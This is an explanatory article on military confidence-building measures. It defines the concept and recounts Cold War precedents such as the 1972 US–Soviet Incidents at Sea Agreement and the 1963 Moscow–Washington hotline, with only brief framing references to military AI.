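# Confidence-building measures for military AI: Cold War precedents and why they are hard to apply to cyber operations and AI

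## What confidence-building measures are and what they are meant to prevent

According to the US Pacific Fleet, a Chinese destroyer came within 45 yards of the bow of the USS Decatur near Gaven Reef in the South China Sea on the morning of 30 September 2018, and the American warship veered off to avoid a collision (Navy Times, *US Pacific Fleet says Chinese destroyer came dangerously close to Navy ship*, 2018). In a statement carried by the news agency BSS, China's defence ministry said that the Decatur had entered the area without permission and that the Chinese ship had warned it to leave.

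Neither statement suggests that a government wanted the ships to collide. Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are meant for such situations. A CBM is an arrangement by which states inform, notify, observe or communicate with one another to make their military intentions clearer, without changing the size of their forces. European armies were inviting foreign observers to their exercises before the First World War (Darilek, *East–West Confidence-Building*, 1998), but most of the modern practice dates from after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which showed the United States and the Soviet Union how close they had come to nuclear war. The term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in 1975.

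Governments and researchers have since proposed CBMs for cyber operations and for military AI. Military AI means any use of AI by armed forces, including logistics, mission planning, intelligence analysis, advice to commanders, vehicles that steer themselves, and weapons that select targets. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre compare AI to the computer or the internal combustion engine, which have many uses, rather than to a single weapon such as a missile.

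### Arms control, norms and deterrence

Writers have never quite agreed on what the term "confidence-building measure" (CBM) covers. Johan Holst, of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, and Karen Melander gave what became a classic definition of confidence building as "the communication of credible evidence of the absence of feared threats". Soviet and East European specialists used the term for almost anything that helped countries understand each other, including scientific and economic exchanges. James Macintosh, who compared these definitions in a paper for Dewitt, Huldt and colleagues' *Confidence-Building Measures in the 1980s* (1984), complained that the term had acquired "a dangerous elasticity". Comparing CBMs with arms control, norms and deterrence makes the term somewhat more precise.

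Arms control sets agreed limits on the number, type or use of weapons, usually with some way of checking compliance. The Helsinki measures set no such limits, but signatories voluntarily undertook to tell their neighbours before holding a big exercise. Borghard and Lonergan (2018) argue in *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain* that a CBM signals the purpose of military activity without altering the balance of power, so rivals who distrust each other too much for arms control may still agree to one. Macintosh classed CBMs as a type of arms control, and suspected that people who denied this meant only that CBMs do not cut forces. Both sides accept that they do not, and this matters to a government deciding whether to sign, because it can keep its weapons and give up only some secrecy.

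A norm of behaviour is a shared expectation about what states may properly do, and it can exist without any exchange of information. Borghard and Lonergan note that norms and information exchange reinforce each other, since talking about military conduct helps to create expectations, and settled expectations make it easier to spot a state that breaks them. Border CBMs between India and China, for example, did not prevent the fighting in the Himalayas in 2020, but both sides generally kept to agreements of 1996 and 2005 and did not use firearms. According to the CNAS paper, this probably limited the number of deaths.

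A state deters a rival by threatening punishment, or by showing that it could defeat an attack, so that the rival sees attacking as a bad choice. A CBM instead gives the rival a reason to believe that it is not about to be attacked. States commonly want to do both at once, and the same message can serve both purposes, which complicates the definition of a CBM, as discussed later.

### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

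Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers important. The encounter at Gaven Reef could have escalated in several ways. Accidental escalation results from a malfunction, an error or an unauthorised act. It would have occurred if a helmsman had misjudged the distance, the ships had collided, sailors had died and the United States had responded with force. In inadvertent escalation, one side acts on purpose and the other sees the act as more threatening than intended. This would have happened if the Chinese captain had meant only to push the Decatur out of the area, but the American captain had mistaken the approach for the start of an attack and opened fire. The escalation would have been deliberate if China had ordered its ship to ram the Decatur, whether to gain control of the waters or to send a signal.

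CBMs are best suited to the inadvertent kind, which arises when one side misreads the other, because better information can correct the misreading. They help less directly with accidents. Each navy prevents those mostly through its own training, discipline and clear orders, although rules that keep ships apart should make collisions rarer. A CBM can also ensure that an accident is promptly explained. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained nuclear detonation, which Darilek counts among the steps leading up to Helsinki. Notification could make the other side less likely to mistake a detonation for the beginning of a war, though it could not prevent the detonation itself.

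CBMs can do little against deliberate escalation. David Dewitt, writing on the Middle East in Dewitt and colleagues, pointed to Egypt's limited war of 1973 and Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982, both of which leaders chose as instruments of policy. He thought that as long as war looked that useful, CBMs would remain marginal, apart from providing some early warning and perhaps reducing casualties. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) similarly concludes that CBMs for AI are unlikely to deter aggression. This limited ambition is consistent with the account of strategic stability in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in which war remains possible in a stable relationship but should come only because somebody has decided on it.

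### Holst's four types

In 1983 Holst sorted CBMs into information, notification, observation and stabilisation measures. The descriptions below follow the summary in Borghard and Lonergan.

| Type | What states do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Share facts about their armed forces, such as budgets and organisation | The yearly exchange of data on units, equipment and budgets under the Vienna Document of 2011, a successor to the Helsinki measures |
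| Notification | Announce major military activities in advance | The 21 days' notice that the Helsinki signatories agreed to give of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops |
| Observation | Let potential adversaries watch | An invitation to foreign officers to attend a large exercise |
| Stabilisation | Ease the pressure to strike early, to build up forces or to break with the international order | The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow |

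The first three rows are in rough chronological order. A rival learns something in ordinary years, then before an exercise, then during it. Stabilisation is a looser category, which Holst divided into three. Crisis stability means that neither side feels pressed to act early to forestall the other. Arms-race stability means that neither sees much incentive to expand its forces. Political stability means that the international order is under no great pressure to break down. Holst accepted that one measure could belong to several types.

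Holst's scheme has no obvious place for rules on how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, such as the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Marie-France Desjardins's scheme, which the CNAS paper adopts, does have a place for them. It divides the measures into information and communication, inspections and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. Neither list is clearly the right one, but Holst's is more useful for asking what a rival finds out, and Desjardins's for asking what a commander must do differently.

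### How such measures reassure

Borghard and Lonergan identify four ways a CBM can reassure, which cut across Holst's types. The most direct is openness about military activities. A general who learns that 30,000 foreign troops are moving near the border will be less alarmed if the other country announced the exercise three weeks earlier and the general's own officers are there observing it.

States can also limit their own military activities. A government may hold smaller exercises, or hold them further from a border, because of how they look to the other side. Such a measure can still count as a CBM because it limits what forces do without changing their number.

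Crisis communication is meant for events that nobody planned or could have announced in advance. It lets a government explain an action while the other side is still deciding what it means.

CBMs can also establish a known pattern of military activity. If exercises follow an announced calendar and stay within familiar sizes, a departure stands out. Holst wanted CBMs to help states recognise the "normal" run of military activity for this reason. Jonathan Alford, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, described the task as separating signals of hostile intent from the random noise of armies going about their business. A familiar pattern reassures a government because it expects to notice when there is reason for concern.

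These measures may not calm people as reliably as the theory suggests. In his paper in Dewitt and colleagues, Macintosh accused the field of assuming that more accurate information reduces anxiety, without explaining how it overcomes the fear and mistrust that distort how people interpret it. He added that most Western writers presumed that Soviet intentions were benign and misunderstood. If those intentions were hostile, accurate information should have caused alarm. This is a fair criticism of openness, but it applies less to a crisis line or a known pattern of activity, which are useful whatever the other side intends. Lynn Hansen, whom Macintosh quotes, wanted to drop the psychology altogether, arguing that confidence building would never produce "a warm and fuzzy feeling" and should instead aim to reduce the opportunities to use force.

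### Three hard cases

About a week before the 2016 US presidential election, President Barack Obama used a line between Washington and Moscow to warn President Vladimir Putin about cyber interference in the election. The two governments had opened that line to cyber matters three years earlier. According to Borghard and Lonergan, Obama's message was that the laws of armed conflict applied to cyberspace, which reads as a veiled threat. It seems better to classify the line separately from the message. The line remained a confidence-building measure (CBM) because the governments had set it up to prevent misunderstandings, while the message was an attempt at deterrence. Even so, the message partly served the purpose of a CBM, because a rival who knows which acts would count as an attack is less likely to commit one by mistake. The warning's effect is unclear. A US official disclosed in February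 2018 that Russian hackers had got into a small number of state election systems, but it is not known whether they did so before or after the warning.

Unilateral announcements are harder to classify. Macintosh's working definition covered only undertakings between two or more states, but the final one also included measures taken by a single state. Most later writers prefer the broader definition, including Puscas (2022) in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute. But not every announcement should qualify. If a government publishes its defence budget or gives notice of an exercise, other states can compare that information with what they see. If it promises never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, they have nothing to check unless it breaks the promise, so Macintosh put such declarations in a "controversial category".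 Holst and Melander's phrase about credible evidence provides a reasonably good test. An announcement is a CBM if it gives a rival some evidence, and otherwise it is a statement of good intentions. A state acting alone also faces the problem that no one has agreed how much openness is enough.

Some treaties both limit forces and require inspections. Darilek describes such a package, which NATO proposed in 1989 for the talks on conventional forces in Europe. Alongside reductions in forces, the allies wanted 42 days' notice whenever a state called up 40,000 or more reservists, disclosure of where each unit was, and wide rights of inspection. One way to sort these provisions is to ask which would still be useful if the treaty had no ceilings. A neighbour would still learn something useful from notice of a call-up, so that provision is a CBM. Inspections to check tank numbers against a ceiling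 would have no purpose, so they belong to arms control. NATO also proposed limiting each state to one exercise every two years with more than 40,000 troops or 800 tanks. This is narrowly a CBM, because it restricts an activity without reducing the number of soldiers or tanks.

Macintosh defined CBMs much more broadly. He included even the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, because he thought it reduced each side's uncertainty about whether the other was preparing a surprise attack. It may well have done so, but nearly every successful limit on weapons reassures somebody. If reassurance alone makes a measure a CBM, the distinction between CBMs and arms control disappears, as Macintosh recognised.

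### Could openness hide an attack?

The oldest objection to CBMs is that an aggressor could exploit them. According to the OSCE, which grew out of the Helsinki conference, the Helsinki rules arose from a fear that a state might use one of its regular large exercises to launch an attack at short notice. Critics worried that a government could announce manoeuvres, and perhaps even invite observers, to keep its neighbours calm while its troops moved into position. Darilek concedes that the early measures did not solve this problem of false confidence. The Soviet Union did use exercises in bad faith in 1981, when it staged large ones near the Polish border to intimidate reformers who were threatening its allies in Warsaw.

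The usual response is to ask for more openness. In Stockholm in 1986, the European states, the United States and Canada agreed to short-notice inspections that the host had no right to refuse. An attacker would face what Darilek calls a "double bind". If it let inspectors in, they might discover its preparations, and hiding them would slow the attack. If it turned them away, the refusal would warn other states, and the attack would no longer be a surprise.

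The argument is good, but it depends on how many inspections are allowed and how much notice is required. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, and exercises called as alerts had to be announced only when they began. Some analysts thought that a determined attacker could undergo several inspections and still achieve surprise. Others thought no sensible general would risk being discovered by chance. No such attack came, so neither view was tested. Holst and Melander had never expected governments to rely on notices alone, and described CBMs as a minor supplement to intelligence. A state that also has satellites can compare the exercise described in the notice with the troops on the ground, and a mismatch would expose the attacker.

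## The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

Armies usually hold announced exercises on their own side of a border, but navies share the high seas, the waters beyond any country's territorial sea, where a destroyer may lawfully follow a rival's aircraft carrier for weeks. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships followed each other so often and so aggressively that the two governments eventually agreed on rules for these encounters.

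### Collisions and mock attacks

The first deadly encounters took place in the air. Between 1945 and 1960 more than a hundred American and Soviet aviators died in what the naval historian David Winkler calls "mostly one-sided air duels" (quoted in Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018). Ships met less often, because the Soviet fleet rarely sailed far from home. After the Cuban missile crisis the Soviet Union built a navy that could operate on any ocean. By the late 1960s it kept ships permanently in the Mediterranean, and others routinely trailed American carriers off Vietnam.

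Stanley Weeks, in a chapter of Goldblat's *Maritime Security* (1992), describes what happened when the fleets met. Ships cut across the bows of carriers launching planes, or got in the way of ships refuelling on the move. Crews aimed guns and fire-control radar at each other, and at night they shone searchlights onto the other ship's bridge, blinding the people steering it. Aircraft flew low over ships or dropped flares close to them. A ship whose work was disrupted might "shoulder" the intruder, pushing against it to force it off course.

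Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US Navy, remembered these encounters between American and Soviet ships as "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken", which he had played against a Soviet frigate in the Baltic in 1962. He admitted that both sides took part, although official American statements always blamed the Russians. Winkler quotes both remarks in a paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). He also quotes Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet navy, who complained that American warplanes shadowed and intimidated Soviet cargo ships.

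The American public learned of the problem in May 1967. The destroyer USS Walker was hunting submarines with other ships in the Sea of Japan when a Soviet destroyer collided with it on the 10th. A second Soviet ship hit it the next day. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, wanted the government to consider letting the navy fire on ships that did this. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, dates the collisions to May 1968, but Winkler and Weeks both give 1967. May 1968 would also be too late, because the collisions helped bring about the American offer of talks, which was made before then.

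President Lyndon Johnson preferred negotiation to Ford's idea. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Soviet warships interfered with the carrier USS America. Early in 1968 the US Navy accused Soviet ships of breaching the collision regulations a dozen times in the Sea of Japan. On 16 April 1968 the United States proposed talks on "safety at sea". (The Federation of American Scientists dates the proposal to March, but the date is April in the navy's own records and in historians' accounts.) On 25 May a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes over the carrier USS Essex in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed on another attempt, killing its whole crew. Pedrozo counts the crash among the events that led to the agreement, although Moscow ignored the American offer for another two and a half years.

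### From proposal to signature

The Soviet Union accepted on 10 November 1970, when Georgi Korniyenko of the foreign ministry told Boris Klosson, the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow, that it was ready to meet. The evening before, a Soviet destroyer had collided with the British carrier HMS Ark Royal in the Mediterranean, killing Soviet sailors. Klosson wondered whether the collision had prompted the reply. Winkler doubts it, because no government bureaucracy reacts that quickly. Klosson also guessed that Moscow wanted to make a friendly gesture after detaining an American general whose plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia in a storm. Weeks gives more weight to the accumulation of dangerous encounters and the general thaw in relations.

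A Soviet captain gave a more practical reason at a reception in Leningrad in October 1971. He took aside an American delegate, Captain Robert Congdon, and told him that the Soviet navy had grown so fast that it had put officers in their early thirties in command of its new missile ships. He said some of them lacked the maturity and ship-handling skill for the job, and the navy wanted rules to control them. Congdon was paraphrasing from memory two decades later, so the details may be wrong. But his account fits the Soviet delegation's request for a fixed minimum distance between ships, and between ships and aircraft, since an inexperienced captain can follow a set distance more easily than an instruction to be careful.

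The Americans refused to accept fixed distances because they wanted their commanders free to come close enough to identify Soviet ships and gather intelligence on them. They thought Soviet intelligence officers could observe US warships more easily, because those ships received visitors in hundreds of foreign ports. They also worried about setting a precedent for the wider negotiations then under way on the law of the sea. American participants later told Winkler that the Soviet request had probably been sincere.

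John Warner, the under secretary of the navy, led the American delegation to Moscow for the first round of talks, which began on 12 October 1971. The Americans mainly wanted to stop Soviet ships from harassing carriers during flight operations. The Soviets objected to American planes that flew over their ships and dropped sonobuoys, floating microphones for detecting submarines. The round ended with a provisional understanding that included all the main American aims. According to a White House memorandum, *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (Sonnenfeldt, 1971), the Soviets would confirm it only after a second round, where they expected some concession on encounters between aircraft. Warner had no authority to negotiate on that subject. Sonnenfeldt favoured going ahead, provided that the American position protected "our operational and intelligence interests".

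The second round took place in Washington in May 1972, days before President Richard Nixon left for a summit in Moscow with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Warner, by now secretary of the navy, and Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May. It drew less attention than the first treaties limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences, which the two leaders concluded at the same summit. A historian of Nixon's diplomacy, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, thinks the agreement was possible only because the Soviets dropped their demand that it name distances of approach, on the understanding that they could raise the matter again. They did so at later annual reviews, and in 2016 a Russian admiral who chaired the parliament's defence committee was still complaining that the agreement named no such distance.

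### What the agreement requires

The agreement covers warships, naval auxiliaries and military aircraft on and over the high seas. Auxiliaries include supply ships and the ships that the Soviet navy used for electronic eavesdropping. The agreement covers submarines only when they are on the surface.

Article II obliges captains to follow the letter and the spirit of the international collision regulations, the "rules of the road" for all shipping. The word "spirit" matters because a captain could otherwise cause trouble while claiming to have obeyed the rules. When two ships' courses cross, the regulations usually give one of them the right of way, and a captain could steer into that position on purpose and hold course until the other ship had to swerve.

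The regulations were also silent on much of what navies do. A merchant ship has no reason to trail another vessel for a week, and no international rules at all governed how a military aircraft should approach a warship. Article III therefore adds duties for ships:

- Ships that operate near each other must remain well clear, to avoid any risk of collision.
- A ship near the other side's formation must not hinder its movements, and formations may not manoeuvre in busy waters with internationally recognised traffic lanes.
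- A surveillance ship may watch, but from a distance that avoids the risk of collision, and without "embarrassing or endangering" the ships it is watching.
- Ships must keep out of the way of vessels that are launching or landing aircraft, or taking on supplies under way.
- Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, throw or fire objects towards passing ships, or light up their bridges.
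- Ships in sight of one another must use recognised signals to show what they are doing and intend to do, including when they are exercising with submerged submarines.

Article IV requires pilots to use the greatest caution when they approach the other side's aircraft and ships, especially ships engaged in flight operations. They may not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop anything near them that could be dangerous. A further provision requires aircraft to show navigation lights in the dark. Under Article VI, a navy must broadcast a warning to shipping and aircraft about dangers it can foresee, such as missile tests, usually three to five days ahead.

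Under the agreement, the two navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés, the officers who represent each navy at its embassy in the other's capital. The agreement also called for a meeting within a year of signing, and annually after that, to review how it was working. According to *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova 2016), a joint committee was to consider within six months whether fixed distances were workable. This promised the Soviets only that the idea would be discussed.

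Phrases like "well clear" leave much to judgement. Two captains could honestly disagree about whether 300 metres was clear enough, and a determined one could exploit the vagueness. But a fixed limit encourages captains to sail right up to it, and the safe distance from a carrier launching aircraft is very different from that for a tug. The American approach worked tolerably well because the navies met every year and could argue about what the words meant in particular cases.

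The agreement leaves out submerged submarines, although a collision between two of them could be among the most dangerous incidents. The encyclopedia article *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this to American insistence, and Weeks reports that the Soviets readily agreed. Neither navy could have followed rules about signalling and distance without revealing where its submarines were. The agreement also does not cover territorial waters, where foreign warships have narrower rights, or what a neutral navy should do near a war between other countries. In 1989 the two countries filled some of these gaps with the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which also covers armies and air forces. It includes procedures for troops, ships or aircraft that stray into the other side's territory, and lets the two sides designate "special caution areas" in tense places.

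Eleven more NATO members signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

### An encounter from sighting to review

The procedures became more detailed over time. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to the fleet, sets out how American crews were to apply them after Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations. Readers can use it to follow a hypothetical encounter from start to finish.

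Suppose an American carrier and its escorts are in the Norwegian Sea, outside territorial waters, when a Russian destroyer appears on the horizon. The carrier is about to launch aircraft, so it has to hold a steady course into the wind. Its crew signals this with flags or a flashing light, using a code the two navies adopted in 1974, which lets them communicate without an interpreter. The group "UY1 - 120" means "I am preparing to launch or recover aircraft on true course 120". The Russian crew replies "ZL1" if they have received and understood the message, or "ZL3" if they have not understood it.

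An escort then asks the destroyer for its course, speed and passing intention. The destroyer answers "RT9 - 6", meaning that it will cross astern at a distance of 600 metres. So far the agreement has worked as intended, and most encounters presumably end at about this point.

In one scenario, a Soviet destroyer turns across the bow of an American carrier that is launching aircraft. The carrier signals the destroyer not to cross ahead and, because the ships could collide, also calls it by radio. The destroyer keeps going, so the carrier slows down and suspends the launch. Meanwhile, a gun on the destroyer swings round to point at the carrier's escort. The American captain has to decide whether this is an attack. The agreement doesn't settle this, but it makes the decision a little easier. Both navies know that aiming a gun breaks the rules, so the captain can treat it as a violation to document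 unless there are other signs of an attack.

The crew starts filming. According to the navy's instruction, the best video includes part of the crew's own ship in the foreground, to give a sense of perspective, and the other ship's wake, which shows how it has been turning. The kind of close-ups intelligence officers like are of limited use. To support an accusation of aiming guns, the film has to show both the movement of the weapon and the relative motion of the ships.

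The American ship promptly reports the incident by message, giving the positions, courses, speeds and signals of everybody involved. The navy's staff in Washington can then use the message to raise the matter quickly with the Russian naval attaché. Under the instruction, these conversations are not diplomatic protests, which the State Department makes separately if the government wants to. Within 15 working days, the ship must also send a full written report with a chronology, the film and a chart reconstructing the encounter.

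The Russians may see it differently. Perhaps the destroyer's captain thought the carrier had turned unexpectedly, or an American helicopter had flown too close an hour earlier. They can complain through the American attaché in Moscow, and the US Navy then has to collect reports from its own ships on the alleged violation. At the next annual review, officers from both sides go over the charts and recordings. Nobody there can impose a penalty, so either delegation can obtain at most an admission of fault or a promise that captains will receive clearer orders.

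### Why naval officers ran the channel

The first of these reviews opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American delegation, told its members to show no interest in Soviet secrets, listen as much as they talked and accept that the Russians could be right. "No posturing, no bragging, and no looking down our noses at the Russians," Weinel said, according to Winkler in *Trust Began with a Lie*. Above all, Weinel wanted the delegates to be completely honest.

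Weinel broke this rule almost immediately. The Soviet delegation's luggage had missed its connection in New York, and the next morning the delegation's leader, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, demanded to know where it was. For reasons he never understood, Weinel replied that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev calmly ordered ham and eggs, and spent the rest of the visit telling people what an honest man Weinel was. When Weinel landed in Moscow a year later, the Soviet welcoming party stood checking their watches until the American bags arrived, which took a little over four minutes.

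On 22 May 1973 the two delegations signed a protocol that barred each side's forces from making mock attacks on the other's non-military ships but placed no new duties on the merchant ships themselves. The protocol addressed a Soviet grievance in particular. The Soviet merchant fleet had grown from about two million tons of carrying capacity at the end of the Second World War to more than thirteen million by the early 1970s, and it was vulnerable to Western navies.

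Leaving the work to naval officers was practical because they could judge from a chart whether a turn had been reckless, and they had the authority of people who commanded ships. Keeping incidents out of diplomatic channels also meant that a government did not have to defend every captain in public. The arrangement also helped the Soviet navy at home. It had long been the junior service in a country that thought of itself as a land power, and now it was the only service with a direct relationship with its American counterpart. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the US delegation, observed that the Americans saw the agreement as technical, while the Soviet navy valued the way it set their service apart. Winkler notes in the Naval History and Heritage Command paper that the Soviets kept the same people on their delegation and were willing to admit fault when their ships had broken the rules.

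The arrangement came under strain in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April the American landing ship USS Harlan County went to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days, followed by two more incidents. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review, due in Moscow on 12 May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) credits a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, with saving it. Cifrino argued that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach and demand to renegotiate the whole agreement. The review also existed so that each side could complain about violations, and the Americans now had eight incidents to raise.

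The delegation went, but declined the lavish entertainment outside the capital. The Soviet officers were offended, and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The meetings became even more modest under President Ronald Reagan. The Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in suburban Virginia. The talks themselves remained cordial. Russian and American officers were still holding them in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

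### Did incidents become rarer?

Writers often say that incidents fell from about 100 a year to about 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo gives these figures, citing a 2009 article by the retired American admiral Eric McVadon, but does not say who counted the incidents or what qualified as one. The figures are hard to reconcile with official American papers cited by Weeks, which recorded 24 significant incidents in 1965 and 33 in 1966. The rate may have tripled by the end of the decade, when the fleets met much more often, or the higher figure may include lesser encounters. According to Bogart's review, Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, which covers 1945 to 2016, lists some 250 adversarial encounters. Three years at 100 a year would exceed that total, so the two counts cannot be based on the same threshold.

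Reporting habits also affect how many incidents are recorded. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (March 2022) said that American units were reporting too few incidents with Russian forces, which weakened the navy's case at the annual meetings. Differences in reporting could distort any comparison of the 1960s with the 1970s, in either direction. An agreement gives crews a reason to report incidents they once ignored, which would hide part of an improvement. But it also defines a violation, so staff officers may stop counting unpleasant encounters that don't meet the definition, which would exaggerate an improvement.

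The decline in incidents is probably real, though its size is uncertain. John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that the number of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". Lehman was building a much larger fleet to confront the Soviet navy, so he had little reason to make its conduct look better than it was.

It is unclear whether the agreement caused the decline. The two governments signed it at the height of détente, when they were trying to get along in other ways too, and the inexperienced Soviet captains of 1970 would have become better seamen anyway. But détente cannot be the whole explanation, because the improvement outlasted it. Lehman was speaking in one of the worst periods of the Cold War. Fewer encounters do not seem to explain the decline either, since Weeks says that the two navies interacted more often in the two decades after 1972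 than before.

Better evidence comes from specific practices that changed after one side complained. At a news conference in 1983, Lehman said that when a form of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans would raise it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets had objected to how American fighters closed in on bombers flying towards US exercises, and the Americans changed their procedures. Lehman gave no dates or figures, but a practice that ends soon after a complaint at an annual meeting is easier to attribute to the agreement than a general decline over ten years.

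### The tests of 1973 and 1983

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support their respective allies. Pedrozo reports that no serious incidents occurred between them, thanks in part to the agreement. In a similar crisis before the agreement, the Six-Day War in 1967, Soviet ships had obstructed the carrier America. The comparison suggests the agreement helped, but these are only two cases. With so many armed ships in one place, both governments also had strong reasons to restrain their captains, and probably would have tried to do so without any agreement.

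On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, flight KAL 007, near the island of Sakhalin, an act that the agreement did not cover. When American and Japanese ships searched for the wreckage, Soviet ships tried to interfere. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, who took part in many of the annual reviews, called this "a very severe challenge to the agreement". The United States protested through the agreement's prescribed channel. As Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, summed it up, the message told the Soviets to cut it out if the agreement meant anything, "and they did". At the 1984 review, Kurth found the Soviet officers unusually open about what their ships had done and eager to restore confidence.

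The Soviet ships had broken the rules for a purpose, so the agreement could not prevent harassment that served some immediate aim. It did provide a quick way to complain to people who had something to lose if the agreement collapsed. All the testimony comes from American officers, and the Soviets may have had other reasons to stop, such as the worldwide outrage over the airliner. Even so, the Soviets backed down and were contrite after the protest, which is about as close as the record comes to showing the agreement working in a crisis.

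### The Black Sea collisions of 1988

In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American cruiser USS Yorktown and destroyer USS Caron off the coast of Crimea. It was the most serious clash between the two navies in years. The dispute was over whether the American ships were entitled to be in waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea, so the clash was not clearly a failure of the agreement.

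Under the law of the sea, foreign ships may cross a country's territorial waters if their passage is "innocent", which rules out activities such as weapons practice and spying on the coast. The United States held that warships had this right too. The Soviet Union accepted it only in certain sea lanes, none of them in the Black Sea. The same two American ships had sailed through the area in March 1986 to assert this right. The Soviets only protested that time, but in 1988 they rammed the ships.

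The Americans had deliberately entered those waters to assert a right, and the Soviet captains hit their ships on purpose to deny it. Neither side had misread the other, so better signals would not have helped. An agreement on seamanship could at most have influenced how aggressively the two sides pressed their claims, and the 1972 agreement applied only on the high seas.

The governments settled the matter in September 1989 with a joint statement, the Uniform Interpretation of the Rules of International Law Governing Innocent Passage, which recognised that all ships, including warships, have a right of innocent passage without giving notice or asking permission.

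## Hotlines, advance notice and observers

The Incidents at Sea Agreement gave naval officers a way to complain about each other's captains, but it couldn't help two leaders whose allies had gone to war, or a government that saw foreign divisions gathering near its border. Washington and Moscow set up direct lines for crises between their leaders. The European states, the United States and Canada agreed to announce large army exercises in advance and let foreign officers watch them.

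### The hotline of 1963

In 1958 Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine Parade, suggested to officials in Washington that the Soviet and American leaders should have a direct link. Gorkin raised the idea with both Nikita Khrushchev and John F. Kennedy in 1960. Both showed interest, but their governments did not agree to set up a link until the Cuban missile crisis had shown how badly they needed it. On 20 June 1963 they signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in Geneva, which created the link for "use in time of emergency".

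The Moscow-Washington hotline was a teletype, a machine that sends and prints typed text, not the red telephone shown in films. The negotiators considered a telephone but rejected it. A leader might lose his temper or phrase something badly, and an interpreter might make a mistake (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*). Typed messages gave both sides time to think. Each government ran the equipment on its own territory and agreed to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. The two sides added a satellite circuit under a 1971 agreement and the ability to send images in 1984.

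### Two wars in the Middle East

The leaders first used the line in the Six-Day War of June 1967. Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days, and the Soviets opened every exchange but one. Simon and Simon examined the messages and found that Moscow had used the line to calm the crisis, as its designers intended, only some of the time. In the three weeks before the war, when Egypt expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran, neither side used the hotline.

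The hotline worked best on 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship in the eastern Mediterranean. Kosygin first learned of the attack from Johnson's message, passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. The introduction to the *Memorandum of Understanding* mentions that the United States used the line during the Six-Day War to keep Moscow from misunderstanding American fleet movements. Moscow could easily have mistaken the ships and aircraft hurrying towards the Liberty for an American intervention, which is the sort of misreading a CBM is supposed to prevent.

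Two days later, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the same machine to warn that unless they stopped, the Soviet Union would take all necessary actions, "including military". Six messages followed in little more than three hours. The Americans told Kosygin that Israel had accepted a ceasefire and did not intend to occupy Damascus, and they asked him to restrain the Syrians. They made no threats in return. The fighting stopped that day. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to level-headed officials in Washington. That seems right, although those officials could not have answered so quickly without the hotline.

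Speed also had a drawback. On 10 June Moscow instructed one of its intelligence officers in Washington, Boris Sedov, to find out informally how the United States would respond to Soviet intervention. Sedov asked an American official over lunch, but by then the leaders had already settled the matter. If their exchange had gone badly that morning, the Soviets would have had to decide whether to intervene without knowing what Sedov had learned about the likely American response.

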